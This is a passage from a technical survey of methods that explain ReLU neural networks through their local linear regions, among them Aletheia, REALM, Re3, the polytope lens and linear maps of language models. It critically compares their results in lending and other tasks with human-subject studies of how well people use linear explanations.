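Sudjianto and colleagues leave the trained network alone and simplify the list of local linear models that Aletheia extracts from it. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Calculate the centre of each region by averaging its training examples.
2. Link each region to its nearest neighbours, measured between centres. The number of neighbours starts at about 1% of the number of regions and rises until all the regions are connected.
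3. Repeatedly join the linked regions or groups whose coefficients and constants are most alike, until a chosen number of groups is left. A search over values from 1 to 20 sets this number.
4. Add any group with few training examples, for instance fewer than 30, to the nearest large group.
5. Fit a new linear or logistic regression to the training examples in each group.

In the loan network, the models x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and 2x₁ − 2x₂ differ by 1 in each of their three numbers, so the distance between them is √3, or about 1.7. The first model is about 2.8 away from 1 − x₁ − x₂, the model on the other side of unit A's border. Step 3 would therefore remove B's border before A's.

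Suppose the new model for the merged group is 1.5x₁ − 2.5x₂ + 0.5, halfway between the two it replaces. Our applicant's score rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Another applicant, with an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.7, scores −0.2 in the network and 0.1 in the merged model. The network refuses this applicant the loan, but the merged model used to explain that decision would grant it.

Step 5 widens the gap because it fits the new models to the real outcomes in the training data rather than to the network's scores. A merged model can therefore correct the network's mistakes, which is good for predictions, but it is a weaker explanation of why the network refused someone than a model fitted to imitate the network would be.

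Sudjianto and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times on each of their four data sets. The table shows average results on test data, where lower squared error and higher AUC are better.

| Data | Measure | Original network | Merged models | Flattened network | Same size, random start | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | squared error | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.084 | 0.335 | 10.28 |
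| Concentric circles | AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.828 | 9.38 |
| Boston house prices | squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 0.0087 | 0.0132 | 3.95 |
| FICO credit data | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.796 | 0.755 | 1.55 |

Merging reduces performance most where the true pattern is curved. On the wave, the error rose by almost half, and on the circles, the AUC fell by 0.045. About ten straight pieces are too few to follow these shapes as closely as the network did.

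Merging slightly improved the predictions on the FICO data. The gain of 0.005 is about half the typical variation between runs, but over 100 runs it is unlikely to be due to chance. Merging left an average of 1.55 groups, so at least 45 of the 100 runs ended with a single group, which gives every applicant the same coefficients. Sudjianto and colleagues conclude from one such run that a deep network is overcomplicated for these data and that logistic regression is enough. The differences among the network's thousands of regions then did not help to predict who repays. A bank in this position should use the logistic regression, and it would not need to explain the network.

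Larger groups also make it possible to estimate the uncertainty of a coefficient. For the largest merged group in the circles data, the coefficient of the first input is 4.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 5.9. Such an interval can't be computed for a region with one training example. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the standard formula is meant for groups fixed in advance, but the algorithm chose these groups using the same data.

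The flattened network in the table is a further simplification. Sudjianto and colleagues build a network with one hidden layer and one unit per group, using each group's coefficients and constant as that unit's starting weights. They fit the output weights by regression and then train the whole network a little more. On average, this network performed much better than networks of the same size that started from random weights. Some of those probably failed because a network with one or two units may start with all of them off and learn nothing.

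Flattening undoes part of the merging, because several units can be on for the same input, and the input's score then combines several groups' models. With two inputs, nine hidden units can divide the plane into as many as 46 regions. But the flattened network is small, and its local linear models are exact for it, so a bank that used it in place of the original would have exact explanations again.

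### REALM

After Aletheia merges regions, a bank still has to run the original network and look up the activation pattern to find an applicant's group. The applicant learns which linear model applies to them, but not why. REALM, the method of Cheng and colleagues, adds a readable rule to explain this.

Cheng and colleagues first train a second network to imitate the original (distillation). For tabular data, the original "teacher" has two hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and the "student" has a single hidden layer of 256. The student's training gives a weight of 0.7 to matching the teacher and 0.3 to matching the true answers. They call the student's number of regions manageable, but with eight inputs, as in their Californian house value data, 256 units can make about 4 × 10¹⁴ regions. The single layer makes the activation patterns shorter and easier to compare, but the regions still need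 merging.

REALM then groups the student's activation patterns around K typical patterns. It measures the distance between an input's pattern and each typical pattern by counting the units where they differ, with extra weight (2 on most data sets, 10 on one) on units that are on for the input. Each group gets a share of the prediction, which is smaller the farther its typical pattern is from the input's. The method makes these shares more uneven during clustering, and by the end almost the whole prediction usually comes from one group.

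The method then fits a linear model to the true outcomes in each group, as in Aletheia. Finally, it trains a logistic regression, the "explanatory gate", to predict an input's group from the input. A user can read the gate's coefficients to see which features put a case into its group, and the coefficients of the group's model to see how that model reached the prediction.

The linear models do not explain the teacher exactly, because the student only approximates the teacher and the linear models at best approximate the student. Cheng and colleagues describe REALM as a surrogate, meant to replace the network with something readable.

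They tested it on hourly bicycle rentals, Californian house values and types of forest cover, with five runs on each. The first two columns show typical errors, where lower is better, and the last shows AUC. XGBoost is a widely used method that adds up the predictions of many decision trees.

| Model | Bicycle rentals | House values | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear model | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
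| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
| Student network | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| Teacher network | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| XGBoost | 89.4 | 0.461 | 0.986 |

REALM was clearly better than a single linear model on every task, and it recovered 45% to 70% of the teacher's advantage over that model. But its error was still 59% higher than the teacher's on bicycle rentals and 18% higher on house values, where XGBoost did even better than the teacher. The student's error was only 1% to 2% higher than the teacher's on these two tasks, so nearly all of REALM's added error comes from replacing the student's regions with a few linear models.

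REALM used the most groups on the house values, with 150 for 13,209 training examples, or about 88 examples per group. With eight coefficients and a constant each, the linear models contain 1,350 numbers. A feature's coefficient can also change sign between groups. The coefficient for house age is 0.74 in one group and −0.33 in another, so a reader has to know which group applies before drawing any conclusion. But the gate predicts the group worst on this table, with an AUC of 0.738, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with almost perfect scores on the other two.

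Some of the 150 models are also fitted partly to artificial data, because REALM adds artificial examples to any group with fewer than 100 and labels them with the teacher's outputs. The numerical features of these examples are very close to the group's average, so the examples help determine the model's output in the middle of the group but provide little information about its slopes, which readers interpret.

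On forest cover, the gate predicts the groups almost perfectly (its AUC rounds to 1), but its rule for the largest group uses all 54 features and is too long to read. That group's linear model also uses all 54.

Errors on bicycle rentals were lowest with 10 groups, at 134.7, and rose with more, while predictions of house values kept improving up to 200 groups. Cheng and colleagues chose 150 groups for house values because the last 50 added little. They also prove, for an idealised case with known groups, that having more groups makes assignments less stable under noise. For their guarantee to hold, the margin between an input's group and the next-best group must grow in proportion to √(2 log(K − 1)), where K is the number of groups. Going from 10 groups to 150 raises the required margin by about half.

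REALM sorted handwritten digits into groups with recognisable styles, such as slanted and upright. But for photographs, the linear models use the outputs of the student's filters instead of pixels, and a coefficient on one of 2,304 filter outputs means little until someone works out what that filter responds to.

### What the network's partition adds to a merged model

The borders of the original regions are special only while the explanation is exact, because they mark where the network's coefficients change. Once someone merges the regions and refits the models, the partition is one of many possible ways to group the data, and it is worth using only if it gives better predictions or clearer groups than the others.

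In one test of REALM, Cheng and colleagues replaced each group's linear model with a constant, such as the average outcome in the group. Predictions got worse on all six data sets, so the linear models add accuracy that the groups alone don't provide. Linear models would also predict better than constants in many other groupings.

Their other, more revealing replacement let the gate assign inputs to groups directly and refitted the linear models, so predictions no longer used the student's activation patterns. Performance fell by at most 1.6%, on photographs of flowers. Predictions of house values improved slightly, even though the gate reproduces the original groups poorly on that data. Since noticeably different groups worked just as well, the precise borders cannot have mattered much. The activation patterns may still have helped by giving the gate a good set of groups to learn from.

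This version is also the easiest to explain, because it uses linear formulas both to choose the group and to make the prediction. A user could apply it without the network.

REALM also did better than two earlier methods, MLM and SEE-Net, which group inputs by the sizes of the hidden units' outputs instead of their on/off states (activation patterns). With noisy data from a surface made of five flat pieces, REALM's groups followed the true edges most closely. The results on real data are harder to interpret. On bicycle rentals, MLM's error was above 800, four times that of a single linear model, so it had plainly failed in this set-up. On house values, the better of MLM's two versions had an error of 0.651 against REALM's 0.608, which is a more believable estimate of the difference. The methods also differ in other ways, including the distillation step, so even this gap may not come from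 using activation patterns.

None of these experiments groups the raw inputs directly. A test could keep the number of groups and the type of linear model the same, but form the groups by clustering the inputs or fitting a small decision tree. If the predictions were as good, a bank could skip the network and assign each applicant to a group defined by a few conditions on income and debt.

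## Case studies in lending, control and large networks

Sudjianto and colleagues also used Aletheia to predict which home loans would default. They compared the explanations with what lenders know about credit, because benchmark data cannot show whether an explanation makes sense to people who know the field.

### Home loans

The original data held 1 million loans with 55 predictors, and about 1% of the loans had defaulted. Sudjianto and colleagues altered the data for confidentiality and used about a third of the loans for training and another third for testing. They then discarded most of the loans that had not defaulted to make both outcomes equally common, which left about 6,600 training loans. The default rates in the regions are therefore far higher than a bank would normally see.

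The network had two hidden layers of five units each. Ten units allow 1,024 activation patterns, but the training loans fell into 62 regions. The largest region held 2,303 loans, about 35% of the total, and the 16 largest held 91%. Fourteen regions held either a single loan or loans that all had the same outcome. Most loans shared a region with others, unlike the people in the FICO data. Sudjianto and colleagues describe the network's accuracy as comparable to the best earlier models.

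The two most important inputs were the borrower's credit score and the forecast loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the property's expected value. A higher credit score lowered the predicted risk of default and a higher loan-to-value ratio raised it, as lenders expect.

Linear regions allow a more thorough check of this than LIME or SHAP. Because the network's score has no jumps at the borders between regions, if the coefficient of the credit score is negative in every region, raising a borrower's credit score can never raise the predicted risk, whatever the borrower's other values are. Aletheia's list does not prove this, because it omits regions without training data. The plot of coefficients also omits the 14 regions with only one loan or only one outcome. But the network has only ten hidden units, so a computer could easily check all 1,024 activation patterns.

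Merging reduced the 62 regions to three groups.

| Credit quality | Training loans | Defaulted | AUC inside the group | AUC on all training loans | Important inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 5,602 | 46% | 0.831 | 0.854 | Credit score, loan-to-value ratio |
| Low | 747 | 90% | 0.680 | 0.584 | Whether payments are overdue |
| High | 219 | 15% | 0.987 | 0.736 | Whether the loan predates the 2007 crisis |

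In the low-quality group, borrowers who were up to date with their payments had a lower risk. In the high-quality group, loans made after the crisis performed better, which Sudjianto and colleagues attribute to stricter lending standards. The longer a low-quality loan had gone without defaulting, the less likely it was to default, while the risk of a high-quality loan rose with time. Sudjianto and colleagues say this agrees with credit theory.

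The findings for the high-quality group are based on only about 32 defaults, yet its model has 55 coefficients. The model's AUC of 0.987 was measured on the loans used to fit it and probably reflects overfitting, even though Sudjianto and colleagues penalised large coefficients. The effect of the crisis would need to be confirmed using other loans.

It is unclear whether merging also improved the predictions. The paper reports that the AUC on test loans rose from 0.8316 to 0.8388, but elsewhere it gives the original network's test AUC as 0.8429, which would make the change a small loss. It reports only one split of the data and gives no margin of error.

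Sudjianto and colleagues did not compare the three models with a single logistic regression fitted to all the loans, although they had concluded that logistic regression was enough for the FICO data. Their figures suggest that a single regression would do well here too. The middle group's model had an AUC of 0.854 when applied to all the training loans, about the same as the 0.853 of the three models together. Even before merging, the largest region's local linear model reached 0.834 on the same loans, compared with 0.848 for the whole network. A lender may still learn something from the three groups about different kinds of borrower, but they add little to the ranking of borrowers by risk.

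The flattened version of the network had a single hidden layer of three units and a test AUC of 0.8368. Three units can make at most eight regions, so the network has at most eight exact linear explanations.

Two of the five researchers worked at Wells Fargo, and the team was testing its own toolkit. The researchers themselves judged whether the patterns made sense, and they do not report any loan officer, customer or regulator using the explanations.

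### What bank validators check

A bank has to validate such a model before relying on it. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes how banks do this under guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. Sudjianto and Zhang had both worked on Aletheia.

Model validation includes checking a model's conceptual soundness, analyzing its results, and monitoring it once it is in use. The coefficients of a network's linear regions are most relevant to conceptual soundness, which includes whether the model is interpretable and suits its purpose. Sudjianto and Zhang consider an input, such as income in a credit model, easier to interpret if its effect always goes in the same direction. Checking the sign of the input's coefficient in every region would directly test whether it does.

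Validators also look for missing values, outliers and incorrect credit scores, which they cannot detect from the coefficients. If a credit score is wrong, the local linear model still reproduces the network's output exactly, but that output is based on false information.

Sudjianto and Zhang also warn that a correct model can cause harm when someone uses it in conditions it was not designed for. The linear model for the low-quality home loans is an example. Its AUC on all the training loans was 0.584, so a lender who applied it to every borrower would do little better than guessing.

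The guidance allows a model's developers to do some of the validation, but Sudjianto and Zhang say independent reviewers should always examine this work critically. The home-loan study had no such review of its explanations, so it shows what developers can find with Aletheia but not whether a validator would accept it.

### Rules for control policies

Woods and colleagues want to explain control policies, which are networks that choose an action, such as how to steer a ship, from a system's current state. These networks often learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Explanations can help a person responsible for safety find where the system behaves differently from how they think it should.

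The inequalities that define a region and keep one action ahead of the others explain why the policy chose that action. To explain why it did not choose another, Woods and colleagues search nearby regions:

1. Use linear programming to check whether the other action wins anywhere in the input's own region. If it does, the explanation is the difference between the two actions' linear functions at the input.
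2. If it does not, change the on/off state of one hidden unit and check the resulting region. Repeat this for every unit.
3. If the other action still never wins, change two units at a time, then three, and so on.
4. When a region is found where the other action wins, report the inequalities that separate it from the input's region.

This can be much quicker than listing all the regions first, as the earlier method PICE does. But if the other action scores higher only in distant regions, the search is long, and in the worst case it covers every pattern. A network with 100 hidden units has 100 patterns that differ from the input's pattern in one unit, 4,950 that differ in two and 161,700 that differ in three.

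The refused loan applicant with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.8 shows a problem with the answer. Unit A is off and unit B is on for this applicant, and nobody in their region gets the loan. Two patterns differ from this one in a single unit, and only the one with both units on allows a positive score. The search therefore gives unit A's condition as the explanation, which is that the applicant did not get the loan because their income is not higher than their debt.

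Suppose the applicant then raises their income to 0.9. Unit A is now on, but the score has fallen to −0.5. The new region contains both approved and rejected applicants. A useful explanation would also include the condition for approval in that region, x₁ > 3x₂ − 1, which at this debt means an income above 1.4.

The number of units that change is also a poor measure of how much an applicant would have to change. A region that differs in two units can be closer to the applicant than one that differs in a single unit, if the borders of those two units meet nearby.

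Woods and colleagues also suggest describing a region by its corners, which would give users the lowest and highest value of each input. These ranges are easier to read than inequalities, but they are not exact. Suppose income and debt both lie between 0 and 1. Among applicants for whom both units are on, those who get the loan form a triangle with corners at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, 0.67). Their income ranges from 0.5 to 1 and their debt from 0 to 0.67. An applicant with an income of 0.55 and a debt of 0.6 falls within both ranges but scores −0.15 and does not get the loan. The number of corners also grows very quickly with the number of inputs, so the method is practical only for policies with few inputs.

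Woods and colleagues have published code, but their paper reports no experiments on trained networks or tests with users. They call their discussion purely theoretical and describe the explanations as "arguably not very satisfying". Each inequality can involve every input, and each hidden unit can add another inequality. They suggest removing weights from the network or reducing the number of inputs, and want feedback from users and regulators, for example in shipping.

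### Re3 and small classifiers

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026) tested a similar idea on data. Their method, ReLU Region Reasoning (Re3), computes the local linear model for one input at a time. It multiplies each coefficient by its feature's value and shows which hidden units are on.

The researchers, from Mälardalen University in Sweden, trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers (8, 12 and 28 hidden units in total) on each of five data sets. The table shows how many regions the training data occupied, and how much of the test data fell into the largest region of the 28-unit network.

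| Data | Inputs | Rows | Regions, 8 units | Regions, 12 units | Regions, 28 units | Largest region's share, 28 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 150 | 12 | 17 | 35 | 27% |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 210 | 26 | 33 | 52 | 17% |
| Phone movements | 6 | 31,991 | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 4% |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 253,680 | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 5% |
| Spam emails | 57 | 4,601 | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 4% |

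Barua and colleagues used 80% of each data set for training. In the 28-unit networks, each region contained an average of about 139 training examples for the diabetes survey, but fewer than two for the spam data. The test emails fell in 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training emails to support the explanation.

Barua and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the data affects the number of regions more than the network's design does. Their results do not clearly support this, because on the diabetes survey the 28-unit network had 104 times as many regions as the 8-unit network. They also found that standard penalties on weights and activity had inconsistent effects, and one of them sometimes increased the number of regions.

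For the iris data, they scaled the measurements so that one unit was one standard deviation, then estimated how far each flower's measurements could change before crossing a border. In the 28-unit network, the median distance was 0.109, and only 2 of the 30 test flowers had measurements that could change by 0.5 without crossing a border, compared with 8 in the 8-unit network.

However, the distances for the deeper networks may be wrong. The formula divides a unit's weighted sum by the length of its weight vector. This gives the distance in the original inputs only for first-layer units, because a later unit's weights apply to the outputs of the layer before it. For example, suppose a first-layer unit computes max(0, 10x), and a second-layer unit switches on when this output exceeds 1. At x = 0.2, the formula gives a distance of 1 to the second-layer unit's border, but the border is at x =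 0.1, so the true distance is 0.1. The "safe" ranges that the paper reports for deeper networks are therefore not guaranteed to be safe.

Re3 also reports how much each feature contributes to a probability, and Barua and colleagues describe these contributions as exact. Re3 calculates them by multiplying each contribution to the score by the slope of softmax at the current input, which is accurate only for very small changes. Suppose the lender uses two-class softmax to convert our loan applicant's score of 0.6 into a probability. The probability is 0.65 and the slope is 0.23, so the contributions are 0.18 for income, −0.27 for debt and 0.23 for the constant, which add up to 0.14 rather than 0.65.

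Barua and colleagues tested Re3 by comparing its overall feature rankings with those of LIME and SHAP. In the 28-unit networks, the rank correlation with LIME was 0.48 for the spam data and between 0.77 and 1 for the other datasets. The correlation with SHAP was between 0.75 and 1. They take this agreement as support for Re3, whereas the RENTT paper took disagreement with LIME and SHAP as evidence against those two methods.

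The agreement is probably better partly because Barua and colleagues standardised their continuous inputs. Each of these features then has an average of about 0, so multiplying a coefficient by the feature's value is nearly the same as multiplying it by the feature's difference from its average. This removes much of the offset that separated RENTT from SHAP.

They also explained the same 15 test inputs 50 times with different random seeds. Re3 gave identical results every time, as any fixed formula would. LIME's rankings had an average correlation between runs of 0.73 on the diabetes survey but only 0.09 on the spam data. SHAP's correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.94. These results matter to anyone who needs to reproduce an explanation, but the experiment does not test whether similar inputs receive similar explanations.

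The regions were even less useful in networks trained on pixels. On MNIST, Barua and colleagues found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, almost one for every picture. They then used convolutional layers to turn each picture into 128 features and applied Re3 only to the classifier that used these features. This reduced the number of regions to between 3,227 and 6,623, but on Fashion-MNIST it increased the number in one case, from 4,220 to 6,523. As with REALM's models for photographs, the coefficients no longer refer to pixels.

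Barua and colleagues did not test Re3 with users. Like Re3, OpenBox analyses only the regions that contain its data, but they describe it as analysing every region and present Re3 as needing less computation.

### Regions inside image and language models

Researchers can study the regions inside a network instead of explaining an output in terms of pixels. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) treats the outputs of one hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network. The on/off states of later units divide the space of these outputs into regions, which the paper calls polytopes.

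Researchers trying to understand a network's inner workings often start with single hidden units, but many units respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Another approach is to look for directions, which are combinations of units that represent a feature such as fur. A larger value along a direction should only mean more of the feature, but when Black and colleagues scaled up a hidden layer's response to a picture of a cougar, without changing its direction, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

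Inside one polytope, the rest of the network is linear, so a step in a given direction always has the same effect. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ in the state of one unit and tend to have similar linear functions. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature may correspond to a group of nearby polytopes. They tested this idea in three ways.

Black and colleagues first grouped inputs that produced similar on/off patterns in later units. The groups in GPT-2 Small, a language model, often had a recognisable meaning. For example, one group in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for patients in medical trials. GPT-2 uses a smooth activation function, so it has no exact linear regions (polytopes), and they recorded only whether each unit was above or below a threshold. They also found that many directions in both models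 had a single clear meaning, so this test does not show that polytopes work better than directions.

Next, they compared pairs of pictures from the same class with pairs from different classes in InceptionV1. For each pair, they counted the units whose state differed and divided this by the distance between the pictures in the hidden layer. Pairs from different classes had more borders between them per unit of distance. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not show this pattern.

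Finally, Black and colleagues scaled a picture's hidden-layer values up and down, expecting the predicted class to change where borders were densest. Borders were dense near zero, but the class also changed when they scaled the values up, where there were few borders. They say this only partly supports their prediction.

A serious objection is that every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence does not show that a network uses them to represent features. Polytopes describe the network's function correctly, but to be useful for interpretation, they must also help people understand the network better than directions do.

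The comparison of picture classes partly answers this objection, because training changed where the borders were. The grouping test is weaker evidence. Even in a random network, few borders separate nearby inputs, so their on/off patterns tend to be similar. The meaningful groups may show only that the trained network places similar inputs close together.

Another problem is that many language models rescale the values in a layer before using them. This keeps their direction but can move them into a different polytope, so directions may represent features more reliably than polytopes do. The two approaches don't conflict in this way if every border between polytopes passes through zero, because scaling the values up or down then never moves them out of their polytope.

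Counting borders also leaves out how much the coefficients change across them, and measuring that change would test the idea more directly.

It is also unclear how to split a polytope's meaning into separate features. If a group of polytopes represents brown dogs on grass, a researcher would want to separate "brown", "dog" and "grass" and find the same features in other pictures. Sharkey considers looking for directions among the on/off patterns, but strongly expects these directions to interact, so adding them together would not always work. He does not know how to solve this. Black and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of polytopes justify the added complexity.

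### A linear map for one prompt

Modern language models have no exact linear regions, but *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to compute a linear map that reproduces a model's output for a single prompt.

A language model converts each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then produces another embedding, from which it predicts the next token. Golden runs the model on a prompt and treats three kinds of quantity as constants, fixed at their values for that prompt:

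- the number by which each normalisation step divides its input
- the nonlinear factor in each activation function
- the attention weights, which determine how much information each token receives from the others

The remaining calculations are linear. Many of these models also add no constants in their layers, so the output equals the sum of each token's embedding multiplied by its own matrix.

Golden tested this on several families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters. The error was about a millionth of the output's variation with 32-bit arithmetic and about a thousandth with 16-bit. Multiplying the model's ordinary gradient by the embeddings did not reproduce the output.

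One prompt was "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continued with "most". Each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million coefficients, too many to read. Golden therefore used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simpler parts ordered by strength. A few parts accounted for most of each matrix. When Golden translated the strongest parts into words, the input side gave words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and the output side gave possible continuations such as "most" and "one". Other words had no clear connection to the prompt.

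These maps differ from a region's local linear model in two ways. They have zero reach, meaning that they are accurate only for the exact prompt used to compute them, because the quantities that Golden holds constant change with the prompt. Their coefficients also do not show how the output would respond to a small change in the input, whereas a region's coefficients do.

For example, the function x₁x₂ equals 6 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. Holding x₁ constant gives the linear map 2x₂, and holding x₂ constant gives 3x₁. Both maps also equal 6 at this point, but the first attributes the whole result to x₂ and the second attributes it to x₁. The true gradient is (3, 2), so both inputs matter. If x₁ rises to 2.1, the function rises to 6.3, but the map 2x₂ still gives 6.

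Language models contain similar products. Llama 3's activation function multiplies two quantities calculated from the input, one linear and one nonlinear. For a given prompt, Golden holds the nonlinear quantity constant. Holding the linear quantity constant instead, along with the nonlinear part of the other, would usually give a different map with the same output for that prompt, so matching the output does not show which map is the better explanation. A ReLU's multiplier, however, stays the same until the input reaches a border, so holding it constant gives the right output and slope throughout the region.

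## Studies of what people can do with a linear explanation

A short search found no experiment in which people were given both a region's local linear model and the region's borders. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* concludes that its explanations give a clearer and more consistent understanding of decisions, but its insertion and deletion tests measure a network's behaviour, not a reader's understanding. Woods and colleagues hope that users will question a system about one case after another until their expectations match its behaviour, but only an experiment with users could show whether this happens.

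The available evidence is indirect because it comes from experiments with ordinary linear models, LIME, short rules and networks small enough to calculate by hand. Most of these experiments measure simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two ways to test it. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output after the input changes. A loan applicant who asks what would happen if their income fell is asking a counterfactual question.

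### Calculating a small network by hand

The closest match is an experiment in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019), which gave 1,000 people recruited online a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small ReLU network. Each model had two to five inputs with no real-world meaning. For the regression and the network, participants filled in a worksheet that led them through the multiplications and additions. They then had to predict the output if one input changed. They could still see their earlier calculations on the screen, but had no blanks for new ones.

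Slack and colleagues analysed data from the 930 people who passed a simple addition question and said they had tried to answer correctly. Guessing would give 50% in each of the first two columns.

| Model | Original input right | Changed input right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| ReLU network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

For the network, people's accuracy on changed inputs was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Even among those who had calculated the original output correctly, only 61% got the changed input right. Some people spent more than half an hour on the network.

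Knowing the region could have made some of these questions easy. Slack and colleagues reproduce a worksheet for a network with two inputs. Their picture shows two hidden layers of three units each, although their text describes only one hidden layer. The original input is a = −85 and b = −17, and the changed input has a = −89. The worksheet requires 18 multiplications, but all three units in the second layer are off, so the score is −4.78, which means "no". With b fixed, the score stays at −4.78 until a rises to about −1.3, so someone who knew this range could answer "no" for a = −89 without calculating anything.

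This is a single favourable example. Half of the changed inputs had a different answer from the original, and some of them may have been outside the original's linear region.

The results for logistic regression suggest how well people might do with a local linear model, since both require multiplying a few inputs by coefficients and adding the products. The participants' accuracy of 62% is not encouraging, but they were members of the public. A bank's analysts would probably do better, and a computer could do the arithmetic for them.

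People did best with the decision tree, which requires comparisons instead of sums. A list of borders may not share this advantage, because a region's border can involve all the inputs, while each comparison in a decision tree normally involves only one. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study by Hayete and Bienkowska, which found that people preferred trees that split on one variable at a time.

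### Two coefficients or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. They all saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. The model used either two of these facts or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. After rounding, the two models gave the same predictions for the apartments used to compare them.

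The smaller model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts $260,000. It predicts $1,015,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who were given a model guessed its prediction for each apartment before seeing it. People who saw two coefficients guessed most accurately. People who saw eight guessed least accurately, behind even those who saw none. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the comparison that put the eight-coefficient group last, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the result occurred in both experiments.

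One reason may be the amount of arithmetic. Another may be that the larger model has a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, which corrects for overlap with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have found the negative coefficient confusing or thought it was a mistake. The negative coefficient for bonuses in the earlier loan example could confuse people too.

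No group saw between three and seven coefficients, so the experiments do not show where the benefit ends. Hase and Bansal provide some evidence about five coefficients. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken computer science or statistics, and later excluded three. Participants predicted a network's outputs without explanations, then predicted the same outputs again after seeing explanations. Each LIME explanation listed at most five features with their weights. The network got half of the cases wrong, so knowing the right answer did not help participants predict its outputs.

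Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on income data and on film reviews. On the income data, LIME raised people's accuracy at predicting the model by 11 percentage points, plus or minus 9, from an average of about 71%. On film reviews, it raised accuracy by 1 point, plus or minus nearly 10. The income result was the only clear improvement among the ten results. With that many comparisons, it could be due to chance, but it is still the best evidence here that a short linear explanation helps people predict a neural network.

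A region's linear model is rarely that short. The networks for FICO credit data and home loans had 35 and 55 inputs. Showing only the five largest coefficients would make the list readable, but the explanation would reproduce the network's score only if it also included the combined contribution of the other inputs. Even then, a reader could not tell what would happen if one of those other inputs changed.

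Participants in the apartment experiments could also learn the coefficients, because they were the same for every apartment. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two coefficients began to estimate prices close to the model's before they saw its prediction, which suggests they had memorised the coefficients. Region-level explanations often lack this advantage. If nearly every loan applicant is in a different region of the network, what a loan officer learns from one applicant's coefficients might not apply to the next.

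### Rules that state where they apply

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, studied a problem that borders are meant to solve, which is that readers can't tell from a LIME explanation how far it applies. In the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME may give "not" a positive weight, and a reader could then assume that "not" is also positive in "not good". An anchor is a rule that states its own conditions, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts a positive opinion". In the experiments, an anchor had to hold for at least 95% of similar cases that met its conditions.

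The participants were 26 students with some training in machine learning. They predicted what models would output when classifying people's incomes, estimating whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and answering questions about two photographs. They were told to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. The table shows their results after one explanation, and the percentages right are based only on the cases they answered.

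| Task | Right with no explanation | Answered with LIME | Right with LIME | Answered with anchor | Right with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55% | 89% | 68% | 43% | 100% |
| Rearrest | 83% | 55% | 98% | 25% | 98% |
| First photograph | 62% | 72% | 58% | 32% | 93% |
| Second photograph | 68% | 54% | 76% | 27% | 99% |

People with anchors answered fewer questions but made very few mistakes. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income data compared with 29 seconds for people with LIME.

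Whether anchors were better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Multiplying the percentages for the first photograph shows that people with LIME were right in about 41% of all cases and wrong in 30%. With an anchor, they were right in about 30% and wrong in 2%. People with LIME gave more right answers on each of the four tasks. A loan officer who can pass uncertain cases to a colleague may prefer the anchor, while someone who has to answer every question may not.

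Results were less consistent after a second explanation. With two LIME explanations, people's precision (the share of their answers that were right) rose to 90% on the income data but fell from 98% to 73% on the rearrest data. With two anchors, it fell from 100% to 87% on incomes and from 98% to 96% on rearrests. The groups were small, so some of the variation is probably chance. But a reader with two local linear models also has to know which one applies to a new case.

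Hase and Bansal required an answer for every case because they thought letting people skip cases favoured very narrow explanations. Under this rule, anchors raised accuracy by 5 points on the income data and 2 points on the reviews, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero. The two studies are compatible if stated limits mainly help people recognise when they don't know the answer.

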